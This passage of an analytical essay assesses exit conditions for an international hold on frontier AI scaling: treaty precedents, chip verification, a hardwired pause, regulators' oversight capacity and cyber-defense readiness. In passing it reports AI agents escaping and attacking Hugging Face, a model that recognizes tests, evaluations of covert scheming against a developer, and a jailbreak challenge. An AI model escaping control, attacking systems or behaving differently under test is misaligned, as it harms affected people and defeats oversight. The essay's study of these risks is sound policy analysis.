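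A government reading this draft could see in detail what it was giving up, but could only guess at the conditions for getting it back. That may be tolerable to those who expect a halt of decades, as the MIRI group does, but it is a serious gap if the hold is meant to be temporary.

### Finke's survey of exits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, Finke (2026) distinguishes between a relaxation condition, for raising the limit, and a termination condition, for ending the agreement permanently. He expects a series of gradual increases in the limit.

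He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, while some states outside the agreement have a smaller but still significant ability to build frontier models. In this scenario, the United States leads China by about seven months. Enforcement is weak because nobody can switch off another party's chips and states comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. This level of fear matters a great deal because he thinks governments that frightened would care less about how easily they could leave the agreement.

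Finke examined nine treaties: START, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol. He found that none of them specifies criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

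This is right about criteria, but some of these treaties did provide for an ending. START had a 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years. The Washington treaty, which limited warships, had a minimum term of about 14 years (Finke also gives 24, apparently by mistake), and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, as Japan did. These treaties are precedents for ending an agreement by date or by notice, but Finke found none for ending one because the world has become ready.

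Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The NPT and the ABM Treaty let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT in 2003, and many other parties still don't recognize the withdrawal. The ozone treaties are a more encouraging model. In the Vienna Convention, states committed to research before they knew exactly what to restrict, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits.

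Finke applies four tests to possible exit conditions. A condition is accurate if it follows the real level of danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and others try to keep it unmet. It is verifiable if everyone can tell that it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out. It has precedent if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

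He then compares seven types of condition. An agreement could have no condition, though the parties could still end it by common consent under the general law of treaties. It could expire on a fixed date unless the parties voted to extend it. It could let individual states withdraw over extraordinary events. It could end after a period without AI-related incidents, but someone who wanted the hold to last could cause an incident, and the safety record of restricted models is little evidence about stronger ones. It could also end once a global AI development project was in place, which would reduce the rivalry between companies but might require unprecedented cooperation.

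Progress in preparedness, which Finke uses to cover both safety research and society's resilience, is the type closest to an exit condition for societal readiness. A council of experts might judge the overall risk or narrower matters, such as whether testers can still get harmful output from a model. Such tests can mislead. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours and nobody defeated the system's safeguards on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days in an open public challenge. For society's resilience, he suggests that each state could submit a report in a set format, with contingency plans for advanced AI. A government could meet that condition by submitting a good plan that it has no means of carrying out.

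His seventh type is deference to a later specification. The parties would accept restrictions now and work out the conditions for relaxing them while the restrictions were in force, when they would have more evidence. His grades follow, with the tests in his order of importance.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
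| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own qualitative judgments, and some are easy to dispute. He grades preparedness high for accuracy and medium for verifiability, but he calls how to determine it an open problem and doesn't recommend any of the specific conditions he sketches, so the high grade applies to a condition that hasn't been written yet. He also rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable, while acknowledging that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user.

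Finke recommends combining a time limit, deference and withdrawal. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic developments in society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took roughly that long, and signatories would need time to stay ahead of an outsider building one.

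I think the division of labor is sensible, because nobody in 2026 could write a good technical or societal condition for 2031. But an extension requires agreement, so a government that wanted to scale could reject both the proposed conditions and the two extra years. The cap would then apparently lapse without a successor, and A and B would resume their race. Finke himself warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire could spend the preceding months preparing for a burst of development.

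A fixed cap on computing power would also let capability rise as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much training (3⁵). Finke accepts that his cap would not pause development. To limit this rise, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods. That makes their agreement closer to a true hold, but also more intrusive and harder to police.

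### What inspectors could establish now

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored data centers from breaking the rules, make sure newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find chips hidden elsewhere.

They think governments could track the production of new chips, or stop it if necessary, through the few companies involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

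Hidden chips are the weak point in verifying an international agreement. Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from public sources and has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. But satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while MIRI's draft agreement would require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. To find the clusters that satellites miss, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and spies.

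Once inspectors have found a chip, they still need to know whether it is being used to run an existing model or to train a new one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an Alignment Forum post, describes three checks, any one of which might be enough: accounting for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wiping its memory every few minutes, or recomputing its outputs thoroughly enough to cut its capacity for hidden communication below 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that had reached the required level. Governments also cannot yet rely on controls inside the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that the suggested enforcement devices remain largely policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

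A joint hold in late 2026 would depend heavily on people on site at data centers and on the ability to switch chips off. A successor agreement would need better tools, and developing them would be one of the most useful tasks during the hold. Verification is also a more practical condition for ending the hold than general international trust, because each side can test it by planting a violation and seeing whether the other side's inspectors catch it.

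### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, which might last ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would restrict operations that training needs but inference doesn't, severely enough to make training on them impractical. Governments would phase out the old chips as production of the new ones grew.

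In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that some chips could have an approved model's design and weights built into their circuits. Companies already make such chips, but the chips are a poor investment while a better model appears every few months. A pause would make them more attractive.

The proposal relies on the concentrated supply chain that makes new chips easy to track, and on the scale of frontier training. Fithian estimates that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and it would be hard to disguise that as another use. This is reassuring about a cheat who wants to advance the frontier soon, but less so about one who waits until better methods need far fewer chips.

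The researchers study only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. In the English version of the op-ed, published in Mint, they also warn that the pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips, and that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. A company in that position might not want the pause to end soon.

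This proposal differs most from the others in how quickly training could resume after a pause. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, companies could return the same chips to training on the day the rule lapsed. After several years of a hardwired pause, most of the old chips would be gone. Before anyone could train a much stronger model, factories would have to start making training-capable chips again, and builders would have to install perhaps hundreds of thousands of them. That could easily take a year or more.

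This delay would greatly benefit states A and B. Neither could rush as soon as the pause ended, and each would see the other's factories changing over. They would have time to finish a successor agreement or restore the pause. But society would also have to wait after meeting every condition. Governments might try to avoid the wait by ordering training-capable chips early, and a rival could easily mistake that for preparation to cheat. The parties would probably need to agree in advance on when production could restart, separately from when training could restart.

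Built-in weights also raise a safety problem, because a capability hold is supposed to let developers keep repairing their models, and they cannot retrain a model whose weights are part of the chip. If researchers found a dangerous flaw, the owner might have to replace the hardware. The op-ed proposes internationally governed scientific preserves where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These would allow some alignment research to continue and would be a suitable place for the first supervised training runs after the pause.

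### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

All of these plans need the United States and China to take part, and neither government has agreed to slow down. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, though he believes it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, which also says another exchange is due by November. MIRI's path places secure channels between officials in the second stage, and negotiations over limits begin only in the third. A dialogue is still far from a successor agreement, though it may eventually lead to one.

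Chinese officials and state media had already rejected Amodei's call for pacing, calling it a way to contain China. The objection is that the leading country can slow everyone down without losing its lead. This has some merit because Amodei's plan, as Homeland Security News Wire notes, combines an eventual global agreement with strict limits on chip exports. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If frontier development slows while China still can't buy the best chips, the United States may well keep its lead.

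The objection is weaker against a capability hold that sets the same ceiling for everyone. Washington has more reason than Beijing to object to such a hold, because Chinese developers could catch up to the ceiling while American ones waited there. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

The country with more training chips would restart faster when the hold ended. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a larger share of chips, or for limits on how fast anyone may scale, before agreeing to lift the hold or even to join it. The United States would have good reason to refuse. An exit condition that required the two countries to settle their whole rivalry in AI would probably never be met. A narrower condition, requiring inspections and a common limit on the pace of scaling, would have a better chance, although the country with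 fewer chips would still have to accept starting from behind.

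## Government capacity to oversee stronger systems

Foreign inspectors could confirm how many chips a training run used. Finding out what the finished model can do, and stopping its developer from using it if necessary, would mostly fall to the government of the country where the developer works. Whether a government can do this depends on four abilities:

- to see what developers are doing, including with models they have not released
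- to understand what it sees well enough to judge the danger
- to decide before the situation has changed
- to enforce the decision on a developer that disagrees.

Together these make up the state capacity that matters for a capability hold. An agency needs engineers to interpret the documents it can access, and legal powers to do more than give advice.

State capacity also affects technical readiness. If no public authority can examine the evidence that the next models are aligned, developers have to judge their own evidence, as OpenAI did when it restarted training in October.

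### Laws and the means to use them

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but each developer writes its own framework and so largely decides how strict its obligations are.

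*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, so a regulator could hardly prove that a company had broken such a promise.

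Some companies have changed their frameworks since then, but not always to make them stricter. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called the SB 53 framework weaker and said it has no binding provisions on internal use. The fine under SB 53 is also small, about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

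The EU AI Act gives its regulator more powers. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to submit frameworks meeting set criteria to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, the Commission can therefore see what developers are doing and enforce the rules, but it is less certain that it can understand what it sees. METR says it gives the AI Office technical assistance, so the Office relies on outsiders for at least some of its expertise.

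Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and works with METR, but it relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily. In the United States, Illinois will require audits, but only from 2028.

The main federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that it has the deepest AI expertise in the US government and that most other agencies sorely lack such expertise. They also judge that neither the government nor outside organizations are ready to test models at scale before release. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, also provided for more hiring, according to PPC Land (2026). New staff would help, but because the review is voluntary, they could review only what companies chose to show them.

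### Outsiders inside the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on companies to cooperate. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so the title doesn't refer specifically to AI far beyond human ability. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which the companies commit to four layers of control:

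1. controls on models during training and use, including controls to stop them hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

For now, the accord adds little to state capacity. It has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the reports go to each company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes that its measures could eventually become law.

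The most ambitious version of the third layer is embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company for an extended period with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Unlike people who only test how a finished model behaves, embedded evaluators can also check how the company trained it and whether staff follow the safety practices the company advertises.

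Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, comes closest to that description. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly criticize without revealing what they cover.

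SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information evaluators need could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI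 refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo can investigate a remark it hears, as the safety team would if an employee reported it, but may be unable to make the remark public.

Others doubt that even full access would be enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research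 center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models.

Gyges's most important point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report. A law could change this, but more evaluators and better access would not. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by third parties they license. Licensing would let a government use outside expertise, but the government would still need enough of its own to recognize a bad evaluator.

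### METR's review of Anthropic

The fullest outside look at a frontier company so far was a separate METR project that began before the embedded arrangement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its report on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

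Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the Anthropic data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing use, staff surveys, and records of how much code the company produced. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

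METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that models mostly assisted researchers rather than working alone.

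The estimate calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as a company's speed. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times.

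The most useful lesson for governments is how much depended on internal data. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. An agency that examines models only just before release would therefore have missed one of the most important facts about the industry in 2026.

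The public cannot check METR's reasoning very far. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said so, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

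He may well be right, but that is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator. Officials with a legal duty of confidentiality could read all 100 pages. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report, which would be a quick way to get it. Finding officials who can understand it would take longer, since METR's specialists disagreed about parts of the evidence after 11 weeks with it.

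It is also unclear who would act on the findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Outside review can still influence a company. METR (2026) had reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and expected the company to revise the public version in line with its comments, but revising a report is a much smaller demand than stopping a training run.

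### Two weeks in June

The US government temporarily blocked two companies' models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. The voluntary review followed in early June. Less than two weeks later, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

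This shows that Washington can enforce a decision on a frontier developer very quickly, but how it reaches such decisions is much less reassuring. Anthropic claimed that the vulnerability that prompted the ban was common among openly available models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority, in which good relations with the government may have mattered at least as much as safety. If a government can ban a model in two weeks but can't say what would make it safe, it has only one of the four abilities.

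### A competent regulator that is too slow

Suppose an agency has good engineers, full access and a clear legal power to block models. It needs six months to assess a model properly, and the leading developer produces one every six months, so the agency finishes each assessment just as the next model arrives. Then AI-assisted research cuts the developer's interval to three months. By the time the agency finishes an assessment, two newer models exist, and it can no longer learn much about the frontier from the one it assessed. Hiring a second team would let it assess more models, but each assessment would still take six months.

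Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so its frontier moved at least once during METR's 11-week review.

An agency can keep up with a developer if nobody may use a new model internally, or train its successor, until the agency has finished assessing the model. A condition for resuming scaling can therefore require that scaling go no faster than the agency can follow. It need not require an agency as fast as an unrestricted AI industry, which may be impossible.

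This solution puts heavy pressure on the agency. Developers will complain, sometimes rightly, that officials are slow. A deadline would protect developers from neglect, but if models gain approval automatically at the deadline, an understaffed agency will approve models it hasn't understood. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would expire no later than halfway through the imagined assessment, so the government would have to speed up the assessment or lengthen the wait.

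### Learning on weaker models

Some people will object that nobody can learn to oversee stronger systems without having any to oversee. The objection has some merit. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic and changed its mind after seeing the data. An agency whose staff had practised only on models that, unlike Astra, couldn't recognize a test might keep trusting its test results long after they had become unreliable.

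Most of the work of building oversight capacity doesn't require stronger models. While scaling is paused, a government can recruit engineers, give them security clearances, write access rights into law and settle who makes the final decision. It can also practice on current models, including unreleased ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that nobody can produce standards and testing procedures at the last minute, so there is good reason to start before the next models exist.

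A sensible condition would therefore require the agency to show that it can examine today's best models, reach a decision on time and enforce it. Developers could then train a somewhat stronger generation, and the agency would have to pass the same test again before the next increase. Its experience would always lag slightly behind the newest models, but small steps would give it a better chance of noticing which of its methods no longer work. The weakness of this approach is that capability sometimes jumps. Mythos surprised Washington, and a modest increase in training could produce another such surprise, so the agency would also need the power to reverse a step.

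The United States would have failed this test in June 2026, but it lacked ordinary things that Congress could supply, such as money, hiring authority and a statute. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a major AI bill was unlikely in 2026. The obstacle is mostly political, and a hold on scaling would not remove it.

### The danger in giving states this power

An authority that can stop any frontier model can also favor friendly companies, punish critics and keep the strongest systems for the government's own use. What a government might do with those systems is a separate concern. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry especially about intelligence agencies and the military. Both tend toward secrecy and central control, and they are the obvious fallback when civilian agencies can't cope. They might test models in secret and leave companies and the public few ways to challenge the results.

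In October, about two and a half months after that warning appeared, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group is supposed to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It isn't a licensing body, but it would be an easy place to put one if the government needed one quickly.

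Arbitrary power can also leave a government less informed. A company that finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model may hesitate to tell officials who banned two models at short notice in June. If the law doesn't require the company to report the capability, the government may lose months it could have used to prepare defenses.

The objection is strong against giving officials broad discretion to block models, but much weaker against letting them see and understand what developers do. A government that understands little is more likely to overreact, because a ban is the only tool it knows how to use. These are reasons to build up a civilian agency like CAISI early, keep the people who test a model separate from those who decide whether to block it, and publish the grounds for blocking in advance.

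It is harder to decide how easily the government should be able to block a model. Calvin complained that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to stop a company's models. A high bar protects companies from political favoritism, but it also makes it harder to stop a company that is about to do something dangerous. As a compromise, the agency could impose a short emergency block on stated grounds, but would have to persuade a court to extend it. The judges would then also need some technical understanding, which they would have only weeks to acquire.

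## Cyber defenses as a condition

People have to find and fix the flaws in software that hospitals and power companies already run, then install the fixes. A court can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't repair this software. Cyber defenses are ready for scaling to resume if the work of finding, fixing and installing can keep pace with what attackers could do with the next models.

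### The adaptation buffer

The idea of an adaptation buffer comes from Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, even though training the very best model costs more each year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Stopping the spread of a dangerous AI capability would similarly become more invasive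 and less effective over time, so she would rather use the delay well than try to make it permanent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows.

This suggests testing whether defenders can prepare in less time than the buffer lasts. Toner mentions that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that defenders can start work before it exists.

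She also says the idea might fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, because the buffer would then be shorter than defenders had planned for. She applies the argument only to misuse by people. Outsiders may have no buffer at all if a model escapes, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, or if someone steals the weights soon after training.

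### Finding, patching and installing

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or disrupt it. To fix one, someone has to find and confirm it, the software's maintainers have to write a patch (corrected code), and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A system stays at risk until the patch is installed. The risk can grow when the patch comes out, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a publicly known Windows vulnerability. A company that takes a month to install its patches is very vulnerable to an attacker with such a model.

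AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than the other steps in securing software. *Project Glasswing* is Anthropic's program for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. In a 2026 update on the program, several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser.

AI's effect on patching depends on who owns the code. In three weeks, companies used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in software they controlled. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took volunteers an average of two weeks to patch.

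AI probably helps least with installing patches. It can help an operator test one, but a hospital still has to decide when to take a machine out of service, and a water utility may not know which version of a program its pumps use.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding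 Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first model of that tier for the general public. The release came nine weeks after the announcement and about four months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February. The public version lacked the hacking ability. Fable 5 would pass cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only vetted users could get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

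Anthropic has since widened access for defenders. A program announced on October 6 has three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, the next adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems, and the highest is for testing infrastructure such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for the highest tier.

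OpenAI also releases hacking ability in stages. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In September, OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. It said it would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

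The results of Glasswing are impressive for finding flaws and much less so for fixing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for its own search of open-source software, which gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
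| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so the stages are not a strict sequence. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it.

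The partners found far more vulnerabilities in their own software. CNA reports at least 129,000 verified between April and July. Including Anthropic's own findings, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that these data come from only 33 organizations and that over 9,300 patches had come out so far. That is roughly 7% of the number of vulnerabilities, though one patch can fix several.

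The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these figures. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the lower figure as the result of the whole project, which is too harsh because that figure leaves out the partners' patches to their own software. But even the higher count is small, and Anthropic should be able to explain why its two public counts of open-source fixes differ almost threefold.

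Garrity also doubts that all these flaws matter. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities that he could trace to Anthropic. Perhaps most of the flaws were never very dangerous, or perhaps the restricted release worked and few attackers had a model that could exploit them. The count fits both explanations, but it suggests that a hold should not last until every reported flaw has a patch.

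In May, Anthropic said it was withholding the model because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It released Fable 5 once it believed its own safeguards were good enough, so patching didn't end this delay either. As of the May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If release had depended on finishing those patches, the public would almost certainly have waited longer. Glasswing is therefore a precedent for giving defenders a head start, but a weaker one for waiting until they are done. It also delayed only release, since Anthropic kept training stronger models.

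### How soon attackers catch up

The lag of open-weight models behind the closed frontier is the easiest part of the buffer to measure. Attackers can usually remove these models' safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025.

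AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that was already behind the frontier at release, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

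CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the lower figure, since the US center also judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to get the best performance out of them. The open models are also cheap to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

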